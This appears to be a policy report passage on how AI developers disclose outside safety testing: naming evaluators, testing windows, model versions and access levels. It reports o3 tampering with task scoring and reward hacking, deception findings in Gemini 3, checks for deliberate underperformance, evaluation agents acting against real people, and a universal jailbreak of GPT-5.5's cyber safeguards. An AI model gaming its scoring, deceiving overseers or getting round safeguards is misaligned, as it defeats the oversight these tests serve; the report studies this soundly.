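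The launch post names the four evaluators but gives no findings, and the findings in the other document can't be matched to them with certainty. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, so it may well have produced the finding on deception, but Google doesn't confirm this. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3, in a post about its work on responsible AI, but didn't say who had found what. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi was disappointed by how little outsiders knew about the external testing of a new Gemini model, and saw no reason to leave the institutions unnamed.

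Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives outside testing more prominence in its headings. It has a general section titled "Independent External Safety Testing", further sections with that title under CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and a separate section titled "Working with Other Third Parties". None of these headings includes a tester's name, unlike those in Anthropic's cards. A reader would need to check the text under them to see whether Google now attributes any finding to a named tester.

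Google has also kept some discretion over whether to use outside evaluators. In a submission on the OECD's transparency website, it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a danger threshold.

### xAI, Meta and other developers

xAI's accounts changed over the course of 2025. In its July survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. In August it cited "third-party testing" in the Grok 4 card, and by November it was telling the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4, still without naming them. The July answer may have concerned an earlier model, in which case the three statements don't conflict. Since May 2026 xAI has had a testing agreement with CAISI, so its later cards have at least one possible tester to name.

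Meta disclosed the least about external evaluators of the large American developers in the comparison. Its entry for Llama 4 is blank, and Fortune reported that AI safety experts had criticised the model's card as thin.

The institute didn't include Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral among the developers it compared. Microsoft appears in the comparison only as one of OpenAI's testers. A reader has to apply the four grades directly to these three companies' cards.

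Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai became more open during 2025. In July, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, it ticked "yes" to outside testing but explained that it intended to share its model with independent organisations, which it preferred not to name. That intention is weak support for a "yes". By November it had named CAICT, a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and credited it with testing for "general safety issues". Z.ai also referred to more specific outside tests of scheming, cyberattacks and the model's awareness of its own situation, but the entry doesn't make clear who did them.

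Outsiders can test some Chinese models without the developers' help, as METR has done, so the developers' silence matters less. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its joint assessment with CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### Government testers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all named UK AISI in these documents, but only OpenAI's two lists name its American counterpart, CAISI, or CAISI's predecessor. Either body could be among the unnamed "government organizations" that tested Mythos Preview.

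The developers differ most in how they treat the governments' findings. Anthropic gave several pages to UK AISI's work on Opus 5, but in the introduction to the Mythos Preview card it wrote only that it had used the results of outside testing in its overall risk assessment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which lets it omit any of them. Google said in its launch post that UK AISI had "early access", which would be true even if the institute had found nothing or hadn't finished testing.

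Both governments have tested far more than these documents show. The AI Security Institute alone says it has tested more than 30 models. Much of the output goes to readers other than the public. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the British findings inform discussions with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. It also says the institute tests models both before and after release, so naming the institute as an evaluator doesn't establish that it tested a model in time to influence the launch.

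The public assessment of Kimi K3 carries CAISI's name, but the centre no longer publishes its own reports. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about a foreign company's product than about the domestic products it tests by agreement.

#### Why a government tester may be missing

A missing evaluator's name can reveal little about the developer, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The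 aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

The official's description is hard to reconcile with the Opus 5 card, which shows that UK AISI tested an Anthropic model in time for its launch that July. The policy may have only set the order of testing, with the Americans finishing early enough for the British to test before launch, or it may have been newer than the official suggested. The Straits Times reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October, so the episode is mainly relevant to cards from September and early October.

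During the same weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people in a cyber test. It resumed most of its work only around 1 October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a card from that period lacks a British cyber test, the developer may not have offered the model, the White House may have objected, or the institute may have been unable to run the test, and the developer could clarify which in a sentence.

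### Why developers leave testers unnamed

Google says in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it chose its testers for their expertise and experience, but doesn't explain why it withholds their names. Z.ai's July answer was essentially a preference. Better justifications for withholding names are possible, but none of them supports complete silence.

Security is one reason to withhold information about external testers. People who test a model for bioweapons risk handle dangerous material, and someone who has found a working jailbreak is an attractive target for thieves. That is a good reason to hide methods, detailed results and the names of individual staff, but a weaker reason to hide an organisation that already advertises this kind of work. OpenAI named SecureBio as a biology tester and described its methods in general terms. Google published four names in its launch post, so fear of exposing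 them can't explain why the safety report left them out.

Government work may also be classified, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this. A developer can't publish classified findings, but it can often disclose that the test took place. NIST announces the agreements publicly, and OpenAI listed the risks that CAISI had examined. If the results are secret, a developer would normally still name the evaluator and leave out the findings. Secrecy would justify a vaguer description of the evaluator only if the government wanted to hide its involvement, which is conceivable for nuclear risks, for example.

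A tester may not want to be named. A small firm might fear harassment or worry that readers will take its name as approval of the product. A developer should respect a request for anonymity, and can show readers whose choice it was by writing that "an evaluator that asked not to be named" did the work. Z.ai wrote in July that not disclosing the names was its own preference, and by November it had named one.

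Contracts are the least persuasive excuse for not naming evaluators, because confidentiality terms mainly restrict the evaluator. The developer usually writes or at least negotiates those terms, and it can agree at the outset that both sides may disclose the relationship. OpenAI requires evaluators to get its approval before they publish anything about pre-release testing, yet it named nine testers of GPT-5 while keeping its confidentiality terms.

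When a developer names an external tester, outsiders can look up the tester's qualifications and its ties to the developer, read anything it has published, and ask it whether the developer's summary is fair. The tester benefits too, because if a company misstates the findings of an unnamed evaluator, nobody outside knows there is anything to correct. These advantages are greatest when the findings are serious. Google's report of "substantial" deception in some circumstances would be more useful if readers could ask the evaluator how limited those circumstances were.

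### When a name lends too much credit

Naming a well-known tester can also mislead readers by suggesting that the tester approved the release. In its launch post, for example, Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", described its safety evaluations as the most comprehensive of any Google model, and then listed the outside testers. A casual reader could conclude that UK AISI and Apollo Research agreed with these claims. The post doesn't indicate that either did, and it omits the safety report's finding on deception.

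UK AISI has said that testing of this kind can't certify a system as safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all named Apollo Research as a tester, but Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that the access outsiders currently get is insufficient for a meaningful safety assessment.

The wording around an evaluator's name often shows how much credit the evaluator deserves. "Provided early access to" means the evaluator could use the model. "Tested" means it did some work, and "found" should introduce its result. A further sentence may give the developer's own interpretation. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the outside evaluators found the deception, but Google's staff judged severe harm "very unlikely" because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its situation. Google makes that division clear in the report, but a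 shorter summary could easily merge the two statements and appear to attribute Google's judgment to the evaluators.

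## Working out how long the testers had

A named tester may have had months with a model or only a few days. Developers and evaluators measure that time in four different ways, and they seldom explain which one they mean:

- Lead time runs from the day the evaluator first gets access to the day the model launches.
- The testing window covers only the days when the evaluator can use the model, and it may close well before launch.
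- Working time counts only the days that the evaluator's staff spent on the test.
- Expert hours count labour, so ten specialists working for one day put in as much as one specialist working for two weeks.

These measures gave very different figures for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI launched the model on 23 April 2026, and SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. The lead time was three weeks, but the testing window was eight days, six of them business days. In that window, three of SecureBio's biologists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the models by hand, or roughly one working day each. SecureBio's total effort was greater, because it also ran automated tests and analysed the results, but it gives no hours for that work.

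This report converts calendar days to business days, at five per week, to compare these periods with the EU Code's 20 business days. The counts below include the first and last days of a test, exclude launch day from lead time, and ignore public holidays.

### What common phrases measure

| Wording | Who wrote it, about which test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "a week prior to model release" | METR, on its access to GPT-4.5 | Lead time |
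| "from April 2nd to 9th" | OpenAI, on SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 | Testing window |
| "This work spanned 15 days" | OpenAI, on METR's test of o3 | Elapsed time, in either calendar or working days |
| "roughly one workday" | METR, on each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models | Working time, for elicitation only |
| "~22 hours of manual interaction" | SecureBio, on GPT-5.5 | Expert hours, for open-ended conversations only |
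| "six hours of expert red-teaming" | OpenAI, on UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | Expert hours needed to develop one attack |

Lead time is the easiest of these to misread. The Substack writer miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 had six months of evaluation before release, but that figure covers the whole programme. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch but didn't state how long any of them could use the model. OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024 but launched it on 13 May, so the last six weeks or so of access could not have influenced the release.

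A long testing window can also contain little work. In 2024, Google gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks." Some groups worked on it full-time and others for one to three days a week, according to Google's report, as quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Over four weeks, a full-time group would have worked 20 days, and a group working one day a week would have worked four.

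Testing hours matter most when a developer reports that outside testers failed to break something. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A single working attack is proof of a weakness, however long it took to develop. If the institute had found nothing in six hours, that would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were sound.

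### The disclosed windows

miclchen collected the publicly stated durations using research by Claude Opus 4.6, followed by spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The list agrees with those documents on o3's 15 days, METR's dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio's dates for GPT-5.5. It gets one citation wrong, as explained below. Where the table names only miclchen as the source, the figure comes from the list's quotations or summaries of system cards and evaluators' reports.

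| Model and launch | Tester | Time disclosed | Business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | Access and testing from 28 August to 9 September | 9 | miclchen |
| OpenAI o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | Access and testing from 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Work "spanned 15 days" or took "three weeks" | 10 to 15 | OpenAI; miclchen |
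| OpenAI GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August, from first checkpoint to preliminary results | 17 | miclchen |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | First access on 22 September | 5 (lead time) | miclchen |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, from first checkpoint to draft report | 9 | METR |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days of testing from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
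| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least two to three days of red teaming | 5 | miclchen |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 | miclchen |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | Access from 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio |

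Testers have had even less time with some releases since then. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision became public shortly before reports that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute, and that request may explain it. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

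For other recent models, only the date of the evaluator's report is public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the date 26 June 2026 and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with the date 22 September, the day Anthropic launched that model. METR must have started evaluating Opus 5.5 before the launch to publish that day, but we can't tell from the date how long before.

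### Fifteen days or three weeks with o3

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR's own report, as miclchen quotes it, says METR did the work "over only three weeks". (The card's web page now has a publication date of 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models came out, so anyone calculating a lead time should get the launch date elsewhere.)

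The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days make three weeks. Alternatively, OpenAI may have counted 15 calendar days of testing, which contain only 10 or 11 working days, and METR may have included time it spent on preparation or analysis.

OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey fit both explanations. The institute asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to o3 before release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" rather than more than three or more than five. The system card gives no durations for Apollo Research, Pattern Labs or the two government institutes, but if the survey answer is right, none of them had more than three weeks (15 business days) of continuous access.

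METR considered the time short. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had tested the model only with "simple agent scaffolds" and that more elicitation would probably have raised the scores. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts at a task.

This affects how to read METR's main result, a "time horizon" that measures how long a task the model can handle. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. If a better scaffold would have improved the score, that estimate is too low. OpenAI's summary in the card includes the 15 days and the time horizon but leaves out METR's remark that the time was short.

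The test was long enough to catch o3 cheating. METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all attempts, and in one task, where the model had to speed up a computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but OpenAI acknowledged that detecting this reliably would probably require the model's internal reasoning. More days with the same outputs might not have settled whether o3 was hiding its abilities.

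### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, according to miclchen's timeline. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR said its evaluation took three weeks, which matches the interval between the first two dates.

The lead time was exactly four weeks, or 20 business days, so GPT-5 meets the Code's figure if the period is counted up to launch. The period up to the preliminary results was 17 business days, and METR's rounded "three weeks" would be 15. It isn't clear whether METR kept its access until release.

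OpenAI had only three full business days between receiving METR's preliminary results and launching the model. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had to check and fix it in that time or postpone the release. A test that ends the night before launch can still inform the public, but it is unlikely to change the release. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a repost of the institute's 2024 paper, says that a testing window must leave time for quality checks and for reporting back to the developer before deployment.

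METR says its evaluations of o3 and GPT-5 each took "three weeks", but it was much happier with the second. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR could examine GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The organisation's *Progress Report* (2025) also credits a new checklist of assurances from OpenAI with raising METR's confidence in the results. Extra time therefore can't explain the improvement, and evaluations of the same length can support quite different conclusions.

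The number of testers matters too. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent "several weeks" on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, according to miclchen. Even working part-time, those experts could have put in far more hours than a small team over the same period.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published the most detailed timeline for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wrote that the evaluation "took place over two weeks", which a hurried reader could take to mean more than two weeks. The dates it listed, all in November 2025, cover 11 calendar days:

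- 4 November: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: It gets a version with visible reasoning and sends OpenAI its checklist of questions.
- 7 November: OpenAI supplies another checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI confirms that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests.
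- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

Except for results that METR attributed to an early checkpoint, everything in its final report dates from after the bug warning. METR had only two days between that warning and its preliminary report, although it may have kept testing until it published the final report on 19 November. The earlier days still helped METR examine failed runs and look for flaws in its own tasks. But someone who read only "two weeks" would greatly overestimate the time METR had to collect its main results.

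### Anthropic's government testers

UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. The institute had five business days before launch to run its tests, interpret the results and report them. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

miclchen also cites "Stein et al." for the claim that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week. That sentence is the first footnote in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, none of whom is called Stein. They took the figure from Anthropic's system card, so it doesn't independently confirm what Anthropic wrote. In the main text they say that evaluators had one week. Both versions can be right, since a tester who gets access seven days before launch and has to report before then has less than a week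 to work.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that UK AISI's testing began on 13 November 2025 and "lasted 8 days". These were almost certainly calendar days, including six business days, because the eighth working day would have been 24 November, when the model launched. CAISI had a one-week window, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". The red-teaming figure is closer to working time, and without it a reader might assume that CAISI's staff had attacked the model all week.

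UK AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026, and CAISI again had a week. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint 12 days before launch but had less time than that to test, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Readers have to search for these durations. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described UK AISI's work in a separate section and CAISI's 20 pages later, among the biological tests. The length of a description also doesn't indicate how long the testing took. Anthropic's account of UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 takes up about two pages, more than many longer tests get in other cards.

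*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the model's release, objected that outside testers were getting only days while Anthropic released new models every month or two. It said proper testing would probably have supported releasing Opus 4.6 anyway, but complained that nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

### Measured against 20 business days

None of the testers in the table had the Code's figure of 20 business days for the test itself. METR came closest with GPT-5. UK AISI, CAISI and SecureBio had three to six business days in the tests listed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues likewise found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

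AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, gives the same figure as the Code. According to miclchen, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when the system is substantially new. A minor update might reasonably need less time.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to developers, because the Code's figure also covers preparation and analysis. SecureBio arrived with its question sets and agent tasks already built, and a one-week testing window could be part of a four-week evaluation. The documents rarely show whether this happened. For Sonnet 4.5, any analysis meant to influence the launch had to be done in the same week as the tests. The o1 and o3 tests also predate the Code, so they can't have breached it.

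In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, Z.ai reported the longest access, more than three weeks, but for tests it had not yet arranged. That could still mean fewer than 20 business days.

### What more time buys

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and can find only the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, adapt old ones, fix faults and repeat runs. This assumes that staffing stays the same, so that extra days mean extra expert hours. If an evaluator has only one employee available, doubling the testing window may help less than expected.

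METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an idea of how much each of these activities can change a result. METR's standard scaffold produced a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR's preliminary estimate was under an hour. An evaluator with time for only one scaffold could therefore have reported a time horizon less than half as long.

Checking transcripts also changed the result. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also identified seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Without time to read transcripts and inspect failures, an evaluator might publish an estimate that is too high or too low by as much as an hour.

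Repeating the same tests can't remove all of an evaluator's uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that width came from its limited choice of tasks. Writing new tasks would narrow the range more than rerunning the old ones. But new tasks are the hardest thing to fit into a short evaluation, because people have to design them, check that they work and measure how long a human takes to do them.

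Yet none of METR's corrections changed its conclusion that the model posed a low risk of extremely accelerating AI research or sustaining itself beyond human control, the two dangers it examined. Even its most pessimistic estimates were well below the abilities it thought those would require. A short test can be enough when a model is far from a danger threshold, but extra days are much more useful when it is close, because an error of an hour in the estimate could change the decision.

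Retesting a repaired safeguard also takes time. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify the final version because the copy OpenAI supplied was misconfigured. OpenAI doesn't say whether a later launch would have solved this, but a few more days before launch would have given them a chance to correct the copy and repeat the attack.

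Testers may also get less done in the same number of days than they used to. The AI Security Institute reports that tests capable of revealing a model's full abilities are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Some now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In its GPT-5.5 tests, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. Usage limits can slow testing further. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that o3's evaluators had higher limits than the public, but not unlimited use.

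### What more time costs

A longer test uses more of the developer's staff time and may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees have to oversee the evaluators' work throughout, and a company may not have enough people with the right experience. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that negotiation takes up less of the available time.

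Some developers also doubt that outsiders use the time well. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recounts a complaint from someone at a leading lab that external evaluators were "very slow" and that the lab was far better at drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators are bound to be slower if they have to learn in a week what the developer's staff learned over months, so the complaint is partly an argument for giving them earlier access to the model and the information they need.

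Security is a more serious objection, since a leak from an evaluator could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that shut off automatically after an agreed period. That is a sensible precaution, but the period doesn't have to be short. The risk depends much more on what the evaluator can see and how well it protects that information than on whether access lasts one week or four.

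The hardest drawback to avoid is that a longer test has to start earlier, when the model is less finished. In 20 business days of further training and adjustment, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, similar versions available sooner, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to define "similar" precisely. One compromise would be to spend several weeks developing tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun the most important ones on the final version. METR did something like this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI's late warning about a bug left little time for the rerun.

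Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's next-word probabilities need fewer samples to get a precise result. More background information can help evaluators start faster, but only if they have time to read it.

### The tests with no stated duration

Most developers don't disclose how long outside testers had. Even OpenAI's fairly detailed system cards for o3 and GPT-5.5 each give this information for only one of the five outside testers they name. The o3 card gives a duration for METR, and the GPT-5.5 card gives dates for SecureBio but not for CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular or Apollo Research.

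miclchen included only tests with a stated or approximate duration, and warned that they may not represent normal practice. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Developers have a reason to publicise generous windows, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones, because a lack of time limits what their results can prove. METR and UK AISI account for most of the tests in the table, so it reflects their experience more than that of the smaller companies and individual contractors who also test models. The list's only entry for Google is from 2024, and it has none for Meta or xAI.

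Anthropic looks worse than its competitors in the table partly because it published how little time the British and American institutes had. OpenAI named the same two institutes as testers of GPT-5.5 but did not say how long they had, so it is unclear whether it gave them more time.

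## Checking which model was tested and what the testers could see

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days on two checkpoints that differed slightly from the model OpenAI launched, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). To judge what a test proves, a reader needs to know which version the testers had and how much of its workings they could see. Developers usually give at least a rough description of the version but disclose much less about the testers' access.

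### Four kinds of version

Evaluators can use an early checkpoint to connect their tools, find faulty tasks and get a rough idea of the model's abilities. But training continues, so a low score at this stage is weak evidence about the finished model. After the AI Security Institute published its pre-release results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint that did better on its cyber tests and was the first to complete both of its cyber ranges.

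Testing a near-final checkpoint supports a much stronger claim about the released model, if the developer explains how the two differ. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research a "representative checkpoint of the final model". OpenAI doesn't define "representative", but probably meant that it expected any remaining changes not to affect the results. The testers couldn't check that before launch.

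Evaluators use a helpful-only version to measure a model's ability. If that version fails at a dangerous task after thorough elicitation, the model probably can't do the task. Success doesn't mean an ordinary user could get the same help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI gave this caveat about its own GPT-5.5 results.

Some versions are not fully helpful-only. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio, but the checkpoints could still refuse because the filters are separate software. On one set of agent tasks, they refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI's experts worked around refusals in their cyber tests by switching from the launch version to a checkpoint with reduced refusals whenever the model declined to help.

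The safeguarded configuration is the right one to test for claims about protection, and it can give a very different result from the model alone. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent expert red-teamers could get the model to produce harmful answers, but OpenAI reports that a separate classifier caught the important cases. A test without the classifier would have counted those attacks as successes.

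| Version | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | "The model could already do this at that stage" | "The released model can't do this" |
| Near-final checkpoint | "The released model very likely behaves like this" | "The model lacks this ability", if it refused to try |
| Helpful-only version | "The model can, or probably can't, do this" | "Users can get this help", or "The safeguards work" |
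| Safeguarded configuration | "These attacks failed against these protections" | "The model is harmless without its protections" |

A model's name can also cover several versions. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra computation running in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats results for one as good evidence about the other. But on OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' 80%, while the standard version scored below 80%. OpenAI's summaries of the outside tests refer only to GPT-5.5. Evaluators can also fail to specify the version. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR clarified in a comment that it had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have said so.

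### The GPT-5.5 safeguards

UK AISI tested both GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using that ability. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI thought this result might mean the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed a second simulation, this one of an attack involving an industrial control system.

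OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public anyway, with several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. Security professionals who verify their identity can apply for fewer restrictions.

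UK AISI got past an earlier configuration of these protections with the universal jailbreak it had developed in six hours. The attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many requests it supplied.

UK AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's updated safeguards because of a configuration problem. OpenAI says the problem was "in the version provided" to the institute. The Decoder, summarizing UK AISI's own publication, says it was in the "deployed version", which would be more serious because the public would have had a misconfigured model. This may be a loose paraphrase, since Digital Watch describes the same publication without saying that the public release had the fault.

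In reply to the finding, OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". It also cited separate campaigns by unnamed external red-teamers and said the final launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". That claim covers the UK AISI jailbreak only if the red-teamers also used it. OpenAI added that later configurations better resisted "previously observed jailbreak strategies", which may or may not include UK AISI's.

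At launch, the public could conclude that a government team had broken an earlier configuration in less than a working day and that OpenAI had responded, but not whether the fix worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) put it more strongly: "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." Its writer, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring gave extra protection, but he objected that a company could release such a model without an outsider confirming either point.

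Hashim is right that confirmation was missing. Outside red-teamers attacked the final configuration, so there was some evidence beyond OpenAI's own tests, but they were unnamed, so nobody can ask them how hard they tried. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failed check. It could have written only that UK AISI tested its safeguards and that it addressed the findings, which would have been true but would have hidden the problem. When a developer reports that it fixed something an evaluator found, readers should check whether it also says the evaluator tested again.

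OpenAI says in its card for the preview of GPT-5.6, its next model, that it tested safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. It reports using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue testing during the preview. That is a sensible way to find gaps, but computing time doesn't replace an independent retest of the configuration users get.

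### Three levels of access

Having the right version is of limited use if evaluators can only enter questions and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model with information about it and time to work. They base the levels on the EU Code's requirement of "appropriate" access, which the Code leaves largely undefined. They interpret the Code's "best practice" as AL1, its "state of the art" as AL2, and its "more innovative" methods as AL3.

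| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Grey-box: further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects words, next-word probabilities, filter responses | White-box: full view of the activations and of the signals that guide training, custom training goals, direct access to filters |
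| Information | Standing instructions and tools, topics in the training data, short statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed methods behind internal tests, settings for running the model | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 requires | More than 20 business days |
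| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", which is a little misleading because AL1 includes the design and performance of the safety filters. They class this information elsewhere as substantial disclosure, but include it in AL1 because evaluators are expected under the Code to judge whether safeguards work.

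*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2 instead of AL1. A developer that claimed to offer "AL2 access" could therefore mean quite different things, so a list of what the evaluator received is more useful than a level.

Real evaluations rarely fit one level in every respect:

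| Evaluation | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | AL1, including reasoning | AL1: answers to a checklist | About three weeks |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, 2026 | Part of AL1: two checkpoints, filters off | Not disclosed | Six business days, well short of AL1 |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, 2026 | Part of AL1: a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
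| UK AISI and CAISI on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Part of AL2: filter scores and several versions of the filters | At least part of AL1: filter design, known weaknesses, content policies | Not disclosed |

The most common obstacle to reaching even AL1 is time, because few if any disclosed tests gave evaluators 20 business days. AL2 has some precedents, since the government testers had access to filter scores and developers have let outsiders train a model further on their own data or see its next-word probabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today, but they used only public information and may have missed access that developers didn't disclose.

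Extra information can't always make up for shallow access. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator limited to a model's inputs and outputs would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger), even with the entire training dataset to read.

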